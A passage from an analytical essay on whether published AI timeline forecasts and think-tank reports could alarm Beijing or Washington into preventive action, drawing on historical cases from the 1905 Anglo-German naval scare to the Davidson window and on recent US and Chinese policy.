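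*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) counts both attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000 and occasions when a state seriously considered one. Serious consideration included, for example, a leader authorising force or asking another country for help. A history of violent conflict between the two states made attack or serious consideration of it more likely (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006). The 95% range is roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. Another team reproduced the result in 2020 from the original data and code, but rerunning the code can't show whether Fuhrmann and Kreps found every relevant case.

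The earlier version, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), reports a more surprising result, that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation reliably deterred attackers. States accepted serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. But Fuhrmann thinks the United States spared the Chinese and North Korean programmes partly because of the military consequences, and that India spared Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation. Such concerns may influence particular decisions without producing a pattern across all of them. The programmes in the data belonged to states without nuclear weapons, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of possible retaliation by China or the United States.

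Applied literally, the other findings suggest that an American attack on China is more likely than a Chinese attack on the United States. Both countries have the history of violence, since they fought each other in Korea. But every state without nuclear weapons whose programme was attacked was a non-democracy. Fuhrmann thinks this is because other states expect authoritarian governments to be less restrained once they have the bomb, and China fits that description better than the United States does.

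Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tested expectations more directly than most earlier studies, which used the power states actually had even though the theory is about the power leaders expect. They built a statistical model to predict future power and found that its predictions helped explain who started wars. As one state's predicted chance of winning a future war against another rose, the other became more likely to attack it. This is the best general evidence that expected shifts matter, because it draws on many pairs of states, not only famous wars.

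The predictions came from a model, though, rather than from the leaders themselves. A published forecast would add little if leaders already expected the trends in the model, and if they didn't, the study can't show what would happen when a forecast changed their minds. Levy had also warned that standard measures, such as the size of armies, economies and populations, miss sudden jumps caused by new technology. An intelligence explosion would be such a jump.

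### Which features carry over to AI

Most of these cases involved a deadline, such as the completion of the Russian army programme, the exhaustion of oil supplies or the start-up of a reactor. AI scenarios also include deadlines, but the older ones were based on things that officials' own staffs had counted, such as railway lines and tons of fuel. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved by more than a year within a few months, and a general staff would find it hard to plan a war around a date that shifts so much. NSC-68 also shows that leaders can take a dated threat very seriously and respond by building up their own forces.

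Losing a vital supply puts more concrete pressure on a state than a forecast does, which is why people compare American chip controls with the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. The loss does harm whether or not anyone believes in superintelligence, and the harm grows each month. The embargo also left Japan unable to wait and see whether the pessimists were right.

Israel was able to carry out its raids on Iraq and Syria because there were only a few key sites to hit, and a few enormous data centres could tempt an attacker in the same way. Levy judges whether such a strike is worthwhile by how long the target would need to recover. Iraq depended on France for its reactor, whereas the United States and China could rebuild largely on their own.

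AI is also a commercial technology, though its civilian status may give it only limited protection. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though it was officially civilian, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian nuclear power station under construction at Bushehr. The greater difference between AI and these reactors is that AI is spread through the economy. An attack on a large AI company would hurt customers and investors in many countries, possibly including the attacker's own.

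The most important difference is that the United States and China already have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking China during their 1969 border conflict, five years after the first Chinese nuclear test, but held back. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in 1991, and Iran did so in 2025, but both were already under attack. No state in the cases here bombed a nuclear power's homeland in peacetime to stop it from getting stronger.

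Finally, nuclear programmes pass visible thresholds, such as the fuelling of a reactor or the first weapons test. In a model by Bas and Coe, a state has imperfect information about a rival's weapons programme and waits to attack until the bomb seems imminent, so it sometimes attacks by mistake or waits too long. Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that the slow development of a bomb gives rivals both time and reason to use force before it is finished. AI has no agreed equivalent of the first test, so a worried government might rely on published forecasts instead, or it might never find a moment that seemed to justify an attack.

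## Historical cases in which a published forecast alarmed a rival

Most governments in the last section got their deadlines from their own staffs and spies. This section covers five cases in which the suspected cause of alarm was a text or speech available to outsiders. These are the closest precedents for an AI timeline scenario, though in two of them the people most alarmed were on the author's own side.

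### Arthur Lee's speech of 1905

In 1807 Britain attacked neutral Copenhagen and took the Danish fleet so that Napoleon could not use it. A century later, as Germany built its own battle fleet, many Germans feared a similar raid on their naval base at Kiel. According to Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German naval race a mirage?* (2016), this "Copenhagen complex" was a regular theme of German popular culture. Dunley (2015), in *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908*, finds the same fear among Germany's political and naval leaders.

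In early February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, told an audience at Eastleigh that if war came, the Royal Navy would strike before the other side could read about it in the papers. He was describing the opening of a declared war, not proposing an unprovoked attack. But *A Speech Which Hit* (1905), in New Zealand's Manawatu Times, reported that one Berlin newspaper called the speech a threat of war in peacetime and another expected it to make Germany redouble its efforts at sea. The British prime minister, Arthur Balfour, thought the Germans were "ludicrously sensitive".

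In late 1904, some British papers urged the navy to destroy the German fleet while it was still weak. After several such articles, Kaiser Wilhelm II called in the chiefs of his army and navy. The only defence they could think of was to seize Denmark, which controls the straits into the Baltic, as soon as war broke out and try to hold the straits. Wilhelm overruled the army chief, Alfred von Schlieffen, and ordered troops diverted for the purpose. A few months later, Wilhelm summoned the British ambassador and said he would probably face demands to mine the Elbe and enlarge his navy at once. He also began discussing Denmark again.

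This is the best evidence in the five cases that published texts changed a rival's war plans. But Britain was also moving warships to home waters at the time, and the German chancellor cited both the articles and the ships as reasons Germans expected an attack. Dunley suspects that Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, encouraged the articles to deter Germany, although the evidence is circumstantial. If so, the policy had some success. During the Moroccan crisis of 1905–06, some German leaders wanted a preemptive war, and Wilhelm resisted them partly because he thought his navy was too weak.

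The evidence that Lee's speech enlarged the German fleet is weaker. In *England and the German Fleet*, Tirpitz (1920), the navy minister, recalled heavy pressure in 1905–06 to ask for many more ships. He says he refused, and that his 1906 bill added only the six large cruisers that parliament had rejected in 1900. Tirpitz was defending his reputation after a lost war, but Lambi confirms that he had announced as early as 1901–02 that he intended to introduce a new bill.

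The British magazine The Spectator complained at the time that Germans who wanted a bigger navy were exploiting Lee. It claimed that they had translated one of its own articles about ten years earlier and circulated it throughout Germany. They had used it so vigorously that an opposition politician accused the government's press bureau of writing it and planting it in the magazine.

### *The Great Pacific War*

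Hector Bywater, a British naval journalist, published the novel *The Great Pacific War* in 1925. In it, Japan destroys an American squadron off Manila in a surprise attack, then captures Guam and the Philippines. The Americans recover, advance from island to island and win. Bywater wanted to show that such a war would ruin whoever started it.

Japanese officers read Hector Bywater's work. The naval general staff translated his study *Sea Power in the Pacific* within about a month of its publication in 1921, and two Japanese translations soon followed of *The Great Pacific War*, his 1925 novel about a war between Japan and the United States. Japan's government protested in Washington that the novel was provocative. Mitsuo Fuchida, who led the first wave of aircraft at Pearl Harbor, remembered studying Bywater at the naval war college in 1936. The journalist William Honan collected this evidence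 in a 1970 American Heritage article, *Japan Strikes*.

Honan's larger claim is that Isoroku Yamamoto, the admiral behind the Pearl Harbor attack, took his strategy from Bywater. In 1970 Honan wrote that it would be "reckless" to conclude that the Japanese had simply stolen it, but he later became more confident. According to the account on HistoryNet, Yamamoto reported to Tokyo on Bywater's plan while he was naval attaché in Washington, then presented it as his own in a 1928 lecture. The Seattle Times' *Pearl Harbor Attack Based On 1925 Book, Says Author* (1990) summarises the book in which Honan calls Bywater the man who "invented" the Pacific War.

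The evidence that Bywater influenced Yamamoto is incomplete. Yamamoto left no memoirs, and his former chief of staff could not say whether he had drawn on Bywater's work. Yamamoto also had other models for the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan had opened its war with Russia with a surprise attack in 1904, and in an American exercise in 1932 carrier aircraft reached Pearl Harbor undetected. Bywater's fictional attack also differs from the real one, since it takes place off Manila and naval guns do most of the damage.

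Even if Honan is right, Bywater gave Japan a method of attack but not a reason for one. The case shows more clearly that readers can take a forecast's military details seriously while rejecting its warning. Bywater's warning was that Japan would lose, but the officer who introduced one translation called that defeat "slander". In 1940 another officer, Kinoaki Matsuo, wrote a book that borrowed Bywater's landing sites but argued that Japanese courage would change the ending. A reader of *AI 2027* could likewise take its Pentagon strike plan seriously and dismiss the ending in which both countries lose control of their AI.

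### The Gaither Report and the missile gap

In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a committee of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the Gaither Report, a secret assessment of American defences. The report warned that Soviet long-range missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959. The Washington Post described its contents in December. The president's spokesman denied some of the press accounts and told reporters that the report said "just the opposite", according to The Press (1957), a New Zealand newspaper.

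When the National Security Council discussed releasing a version of the report, Vice President Richard Nixon said that the newspaper accounts were much worse than the original. He saw little harm in publishing the recommendations but agreed that publishing the timetable would be dangerous. Moscow could have learned from the timetable when the United States expected to be weakest, which would have been more an invitation to attack than a cause for alarm.

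Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had, so the danger was smaller than it looked. In August 1957 they had announced a missile that could reach any part of the globe, and Nikita Khrushchev kept boasting about it. They could learn from the leak that Americans believed the boasts. In *The Growing Missile Gap*, Phillips (1959) quoted one of the boasts and asked whether the Soviet Union would soon be able to attack without fear of retaliation.

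Eisenhower had reassuring photographs from U-2 spy planes and ignored most of the Gaither recommendations, according to *This Day In History*, though he spent more on missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, then continued the American build-up after his officials found that the gap favoured the United States. Khrushchev's public claims had therefore helped alarm the United States into outbuilding the Soviet Union.

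In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, exposed Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet nuclear strength by announcing that, even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year. Historians commonly list the missile imbalance among his motives, along with protecting Cuba from invasion. The speech may have made the imbalance a more urgent problem by making it public, but Khrushchev already knew that he was behind.

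### American nuclear primacy, 2006

*The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (Lieber and Press, 2006), published in *Foreign Affairs*, argued that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. Lieber and Press published a more technical version in *International Security*.

Their computer model assigned American warheads to Russian targets. The most accurate weapons went to the hardest targets, and the fastest to the forces that could react soonest. For each warhead, the model used a standard formula:

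chance of destroying the target = *r* × (1 − 0.5^((*L*/*C*)²)).

Here *r* is the chance that the weapon works, *L* is the distance within which its explosion destroys the target, and *C* is the typical miss, the distance from the target within which half of such warheads land. Suppose *r* is 80% and *L* is twice *C*. One warhead then has a 75% chance of destroying a missile silo, and four have a 99.6% chance if their failures are independent. With four warheads aimed at each of 100 silos, the chance of destroying all of them is about 68%. If the typical miss were twice as large, that chance would be about one in a million. These inputs are invented, but they show why improvements in accuracy mattered so much to the argument.

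In the model, a surprise attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, missile submarine and land-based intercontinental missile. The result still held when American weapons were 20% less accurate than Lieber and Press assumed. But the attack depended on catching Russia at its peacetime level of alert, with most submarines in port and most mobile launchers at their bases. Lieber and Press expected an attack on an alerted force to fail. Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, replied that they had also relied on questionable assumptions about the state of Russia's forces.

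The articles caused an uproar in Russia, where some commentators saw them as an American government plot to intimidate the country. Yegor Gaidar, a liberal former prime minister, wrote in the Financial Times that they had "an explosive effect". The Christian Science Monitor's *In Moscow, buzz over arms race II* quotes his warning that anyone hoping to push Russia and China into cooperating on missiles could hardly have found a better way. In a leaked cable, the U.S. Embassy in Moscow (2006) reported that Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control expert, believed fear of American nuclear blackmail was especially strong in the defence ministry. He thought Russia would spend more on nuclear weapons if the United States tried to intimidate it through nuclear primacy.

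There is little evidence that the articles changed Russian forces. Russia was already deploying a new land-based missile, the Topol-M, and testing a submarine missile, the Bulava. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, called American primacy a fiction but warned that it might become real if Russia neglected its defences, an argument that supported the military's case for funding. Russia did eventually help China build an early-warning system for missile attacks, as Vladimir Putin announced in 2019. By then, Russia's annexation of Crimea and the sanctions that followed had given the two countries much stronger reasons to cooperate than the articles had.

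The Chinese reaction was calmer. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, called American nuclear primacy a "paper tiger with whitened teeth". China had long lived with a small, vulnerable arsenal and was already developing road-mobile missiles before 2006.

### The Davidson window

On 9 March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that the threat to Taiwan was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years". He had just sent Congress his command's spending priorities up to 2027, as USNI News (2021) reported. People soon called the period the Davidson window.

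Six years from 2021 is 2027, the centenary of China's armed forces. In 2020 the Chinese leadership had already set military goals for that anniversary. Davidson later connected the date to a possible change of leadership in Beijing, according to ANI (2021). In 2023 the CIA director, William Burns, said that Xi Jinping had ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade, but many people treated the date as a deadline. Culver, a former CIA analyst, describes the American security establishment as "fixated" on it. A range of years in which China might act had come to be read as a prediction that it would act in 2027, much as newspapers later misread the modal year in *AI 2027*.

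Taiwan also planned around 2027. Its defence minister wanted the armed forces to reach a high level of readiness by that year (Taipei Times, 2025), and Domino Theory's *Is China Invading Taiwan in 2027?* says that the island's main annual exercise simulated a 2027 attack. In November 2025, President Lai Ching-te said that Beijing aimed to unify Taiwan by force by 2027. His office then explained that he meant Beijing aimed to be prepared to do so by then (Taipei Times, 2025).

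American intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that China had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agencies saw no fixed timeline for unification, and that Chinese officials recognised an invasion would carry a high risk of failure. This assessment of China's intentions is compatible with the Pentagon's view of its capabilities in late 2025, which was that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027.

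Beijing dismissed the supposed deadline, and nothing shows that Davidson's words changed its plans. But Kan (2026), in testimony to a House committee, accused China of using the American warning. An American admiral's warning may help a government that wants Taiwan to believe resistance is hopeless.

### What the rivals learned

No government in the five cases attacked because of something it had read. Published texts caused an outcry in Germany in 1905 and in Russia in 2006, but only the German case includes a documented change of war plans soon afterwards. American and Taiwanese preparations changed after the missile-gap and Davidson warnings, but those warnings described a threat from a rival and reinforced what the readers' own governments were saying.

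A useful test is whether the rival did something it had not already planned. Wilhelm's orders about Denmark pass at least in part, because planners had considered the operation before but set it aside for lack of troops. Tirpitz's cruisers and Russia's new missiles fail the test, and in both countries the text was most useful to people who already wanted more weapons, because they could quote it in public.

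The texts gave rival governments what seemed to be new evidence of intentions. A British minister talked openly about striking first, and two American professors published in a magazine that Russians associated with official thinking. The texts added little about military strength, since German admirals could already count British battleships and Russian commanders knew how rarely their own submarines went to sea. The side that published them often failed to see their effect. In January 1905 the German ambassador in London wrote that the British "do not realise that we fear them".

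AI forecasts differ from these cases because they concern superintelligent systems that don't exist yet and so can't be counted. A scenario might therefore influence a rival's estimate of future capabilities more than Lee or Lieber and Press could. It might also influence that estimate less, because a general staff has nothing to check it against.

These five cases can't show how often publication is dangerous, because forecasts that alarmed nobody are easily forgotten. They also leave out warnings kept secret, such as the fission research that physicists withheld in 1940. And a government may act on a forecast without ever mentioning it.

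### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast can make the event it describes more likely (self-fulfilling) or less likely (self-defeating) by changing how people act. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can send its customers to withdraw their money, and a flood warning can lead a town to raise its walls.

Suppose a forecaster announces that war has a probability *p*, and readers' reactions change the true probability to *f*(*p*). If *f*(*p*) = 0.02 + 0.1*p*, announcing a 30% chance of war raises the true chance from 2% to 5%, so the forecast does harm even though it is still far too high. If instead *f*(*p*) = 0.3 − 0.5*p*, announcing 30% lowers the true chance from 30% to 15%. The warning is useful, but the forecaster will probably look wrong. An accurate forecast would have to account for readers' reactions to it, which means announcing about 2.2% in the first example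 and 20% in the second.

The missile gap forecast was wrong from the start, but American fears of Soviet superiority encouraged a build-up that made such superiority even less likely. In the case of the Davidson window, preparations for 2027 may deter an invasion, or they may persuade Beijing that its chances will be worse if it waits. If 2027 passes peacefully, it will be hard to tell whether the warning helped or whether China never intended to invade that year.

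An AI scenario usually contains several predictions, and reactions to it may affect each one differently. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2028 could attract money and talent that make that date more likely, but a forecast that the United States will then dominate China could prevent that outcome, because China might speed up its own programme, steal American models or sabotage the data centres before the lead became decisive.

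## How Beijing and Washington have responded so far

In the historical cases, the useful test was whether the rival did something it had not already planned. For AI, it helps to separate attention, belief and action. An official who mentions a scenario has paid attention to it. An official who plans for one country to gain lasting dominance believes the scenario's main claim, wherever the idea came from. A government acts when it changes its laws, budget or forces. In both Beijing and Washington, a think tank's proposal or a company chief's ambition should not be counted as government policy.

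### Chinese readers of *AI 2027*

Chinese media reported on *AI 2027* in the weeks after it appeared in April 2025. According to one informal account from that spring, many of the reports left out the contest between OpenBrain and DeepCent and concentrated on the technology or on philosophical questions. They also tended to omit details that made China look weak, such as DeepCent's shortage of compute and the theft of an American model. Censorship or editors' guesses about what readers wanted could explain these omissions. Anyone who read only these versions learned that superintelligence might arrive in 2027, but not what the United States might do with it.

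This shows that journalists are paying attention, but it is weak evidence about the leadership, whose staff can read the English original. The leaders' public silence is also weak evidence that they are calm, because the Communist Party debates such matters in private. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that China's leaders are alarmed, that alarmed leaders would show some sign of it half the time, and that calm leaders would appear to show one a tenth of the time. Seeing no sign should then lower the outsider's estimate only to about 12%.

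### AlphaGo and the Chinese armed forces

Better evidence exists about how Chinese officers reacted to an actual AI system. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. According to Xiao (2025), a study of the Chinese military's reaction cited by Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers counted DeepMind as part of American strength, even though it was a private American company's London subsidiary. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, described in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) how Chinese officers discussed AlphaGo's victory at seminars and wrote of a future in which combat becomes too fast for human minds.

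This is evidence of belief as well as attention, and the belief matters for forecasts because a reader who sees American companies as arms of the state may take an essay by Amodei as a hint of what Washington intends. Patell and Guest point out that the companies do have ties to the government. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But a rival could believe the ties were close even if they were loose.

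In July 2017 China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised on the plan told The New York Times that AlphaGo's victory had been a kind of Sputnik moment for China. Beijing responded by investing, much as Washington did after the first Soviet atomic test. AlphaGo wasn't the only cause, since China already wanted to move into advanced industries and the Obama administration had published its own AI strategy in 2016. AlphaGo's victory was also a demonstration that millions of people watched, while a forecast of superintelligence offers no comparable demonstration to a sceptical general.

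### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

If China's leaders believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest, they would presumably try to build it first. Whether they are trying is disputed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence. He thought the story of a two-sided race came largely from the United States and could bring about the race it described. Rendall and colleagues also concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

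China's published plans mostly support this view. The AI Plus plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. One of its targets is for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. Aschenbrenner's scenario places AGI in the same year, but China's target is for adoption. *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a panel it held, reports that participants contrasted this plan with American companies' emphasis on breakthroughs and cautioned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race to AGI.

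The evidence on the other side comes mainly from companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the final goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder has also named AGI as his company's aim. Treating these statements as Beijing's policy would repeat the inference that Chinese officers made about DeepMind. The Politburo did call for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, but the phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

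In the CNAS report, Stokes examined China's approach using four interpretations and concluded that it was a messy mixture of all of them. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. This seems the most accurate summary, since it allows for a government that funds AGI research without staking its economy on the result.

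Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's decision to put adoption first both to constraints on Chinese industry and to Beijing's own priorities. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* puts more weight on the constraints, which it traces largely to American export controls. On this account, China can't buy enough advanced chips, so it has settled for spreading cheap models that are nearly as good as the leaders' and that anyone can download.

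The two explanations have different implications for preemptive action. A government that prefers adoption because it doubts superintelligence would be decisive has no reason to attack over it. One that believes in superintelligence but can't get the chips is in the position of the declining state in the bargaining models. Both would publish much the same industrial plans, but a sudden increase in China's chip supply would help tell them apart, because only the second government would be expected to put most of the new chips into training the largest possible models.

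China may also be pursuing a strategy of fast following, in which it lets American companies pay for the breakthroughs and copies them a few months later. A government could believe in AGI and still choose this strategy, but not if it thought a lead of a few months would be permanent. It would want American laboratories to keep working and American models to remain accessible.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument also matters for American behaviour. If Washington wrongly believes that China is racing, it may think it has to defend a monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the likelier motive for a preventive attack.

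### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involved in models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

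The controls show that Beijing regards some of its AI as worth keeping, but they are much weaker evidence that it fears an American superintelligence. They would not slow American laboratories, which don't depend on Chinese technology, or give China more chips. They fall within what Mueller counts as normal peaceful competition.

Other motives explain the draft at least as well. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China for years, so Beijing may want something of its own to trade away in negotiations. It may also want to stop Chinese start-ups from moving their research abroad. China has used export restrictions for ordinary commercial reasons before. In 2020, it restricted exports of recommendation algorithms while Washington was trying to force a sale of TikTok.

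### What Washington believes

Senior Americans have expressed belief in an AI race far more openly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas became popular in policy circles after ChatGPT's release in November 2022: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to get it would gain lasting dominance. Important members of the Biden administration grew worried about AGI, and the administration settled on using chips to slow China down. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* assume the same three ideas, so by the standard above, Washington held the relevant beliefs while it acted against China.

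The published scenarios can't have started this policy, though, because the first sweeping chip controls date from October 2022, before ChatGPT and well before either text. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Officials justified the controls by pointing to weapons design and military computing, which would have been reason enough without AGI. Aschenbrenner wrote for an audience in Washington that already agreed with much of what he said.

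In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI at the top of its recommendations. Five months earlier, Aschenbrenner had predicted a government AGI project and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The timing fits the idea that his essay influenced the commission but doesn't prove it, because people had compared AI with the atomic bomb for years. The commission's job is to look for dangers from China, so it was likely to find some. It cannot spend money or set policy, so its report only shows what advisers believed.

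A Chinese analyst might have trouble seeing the distinction. The commission belongs to the legislature, its members are public figures, and it proposed racing. An American who found the same words in a report to the National People's Congress would probably take them as a sign of what Beijing meant to do. In November 2025 the Trump administration itself compared the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research at the national laboratories, to the Manhattan Project. The mission differs from what the commission proposed, but a foreign reader could easily connect the two.

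Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. He told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. *AI 2027* has two endings, partly to show how dangerous this reasoning could be.

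Vance's answer shows that he paid attention to *AI 2027* and believed some of it. But in February 2025, two months before it came out, he had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He seems to have fitted the scenario into a view he already held, much as Kinoaki Matsuo did with Bywater's novel.

Donald Trump has made the bluntest remarks. He has declared that whoever wins AI wins, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." They also cite a New York Times article of 14 September 2026 in whose headline Trump says that a smart president is all anyone needs to rein in AI. The argument that week was about whether to regulate American companies, and talk of a race is useful to a president who doesn't want to regulate them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had made a similar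 case in August, praising actions that speed up American innovation and slow rivals. The remarks are therefore poor evidence that Trump believes in a decisive strategic advantage.

Trump's remarks can still do harm. Chinese officials hear an American president describe AI as a contest that one country wins outright, and they may not know or care that he was speaking in a domestic dispute. On the other hand, his confidence is mildly reassuring about American behaviour, since a leader who expects to stay ahead has no reason to attack a rival for catching up.

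American security agencies sounded less confident. On 8 September 2026, three of them accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

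If the accusation is right, Chinese companies are doing roughly what Anthropic's scenario paper describes. Commercial motives are enough to explain this, since copying a good model is cheaper than inventing one. The accusation shows that American officials worry about losing their lead, and so far they have responded with an advisory.

### The CNAS report

None of the texts above proposes force, but Jacob Stokes, a former national security staffer in the Obama administration, discusses it in *Superpowers and AGI*, the CNAS report of August 2026. Most of his analysis is cautious. He argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to use it for valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which could sometimes prove unworkable. He considers five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information,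 new weapons, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home. He also looks for limits to each, since he thinks the debate "often veers into the fantastical".

Stokes then divides the future into phases. Both countries first pursue AGI, then one gets close to it or reaches it before the other, and eventually both have it. He warns that the phases may blur together if AGI's arrival is neither sudden nor visible. The strike option applies in the middle phases, when China is about to get AGI first or already has it. The United States currently leads by months, but Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics.

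Most of his nine recommendations would alarm nobody. He says Washington should open diplomatic channels on AI with China as well as with allies, track the inputs to AGI, and help American society absorb its effects. The most hostile recommendations are the exercise on how to stop China from developing AGI and the preparations to steal the technology. Guancha noted his admission that, for decades, American intelligence hasn't been organised to steal technical secrets.

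The full report recommends that the government consider the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures, including strikes on data centres. The executive summary doesn't mention the strikes. Planners would have to decide which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

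Stokes warned, in a passage Developpez.com translated, that strikes would be the option most likely to lead to war. He has more hope for sabotage. In the Futurism article *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes his suggestion that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the description fits whichever country is behind. At present that is China, so officials in Beijing could use the passage as a list of options.

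An exercise of this kind and a search for targets would look to China like the first steps of a plan to attack. Running an exercise isn't the same as preparing an attack, though, and it might well persuade the participants that strikes would fail. Better monitoring would also reduce the danger of acting on a false alarm.

### What the press did with it

Coverage soon dropped Stokes's conditions. On 4 September, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), described the strikes as a proposal, though Stokes had raised them as an option to be examined. The same day, Wilkins wrote that Stokes's idea was to bomb the data centres "to smithereens" and that his report assumes AGI is inevitable, though Stokes assumes its arrival only for the sake of argument. A week later, *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), on the German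 technology site WinFuture, announced that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. Collins's headline at TechRadar was an imperative, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026).

In about eight days, journalists in friendly countries, not governments, turned "consider whether this is feasible" into "bomb them". Most of them worked from one newspaper story, and an automated summary contributed to the change. A Chinese official who relied on the American and German press would have come away with a worse impression than one who relied on the original.

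Guancha acknowledged that the report wasn't American policy, but argued that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere. 看看新闻全球眼, a Shanghai broadcaster's news service, was harsher and said the report exposed America's "black hand". According to WinFuture, Chinese state media compared armed attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism.

These responses show that the writers paid attention to the report, but they seem to have taken it as evidence of American intentions and learned little from it about AGI. German readers took Arthur Lee's speech in 1905 as evidence of British intentions in much the same way. Guancha described AGI as an unrealised technical hypothesis and was angry that Americans would use it as a reason to attack. Such outrage also attracts readers and helps a government that wants to portray the United States as reckless, so the amount of it is a poor measure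 of fear. None of these responses was a change in Chinese policy or forces. Beijing already had good reasons to move or protect its data centres after Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in March, so doing either would not by itself show that it was responding to the report.

### Diplomacy

Meanwhile, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to Stokes's CNAS report. In July, Reuters reported, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. More talks were due in Washington in September, and Stokes thought the best anyone could hope for was that both sides would call them constructive.

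The channel is a step that both governments took, and it shows that AI now has their leaders' attention. But either leader could have agreed to it without accepting the scenarios' predictions about AI. In May, Trump described the subject as guardrails, which could mean keeping AI away from terrorists or nuclear launch decisions. Both presidents also wanted a calmer relationship for the sake of trade.

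China's public complaints have been about exclusion. On 19 August, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded to reports that Washington would forbid its AI partners to join rival arrangements. Lin said China firmly opposed making countries pick sides on AI, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent within two years would have more urgent concerns than which countries join an AI partnership, but it might raise them only in private and make the same complaints in public.

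## Chip supply and Taiwan

The United States has tried to slow Chinese AI mainly by restricting the chips and chipmaking machines that China can buy. Scenarios in which China does something similar to the United States usually involve Taiwan, as *AI 2027* does. Members of Congress have also connected AI to Taiwan. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan* (2025) describes a House hearing that covered both the prospect of AI surpassing people by 2029 and the growing value of Taiwanese chips.

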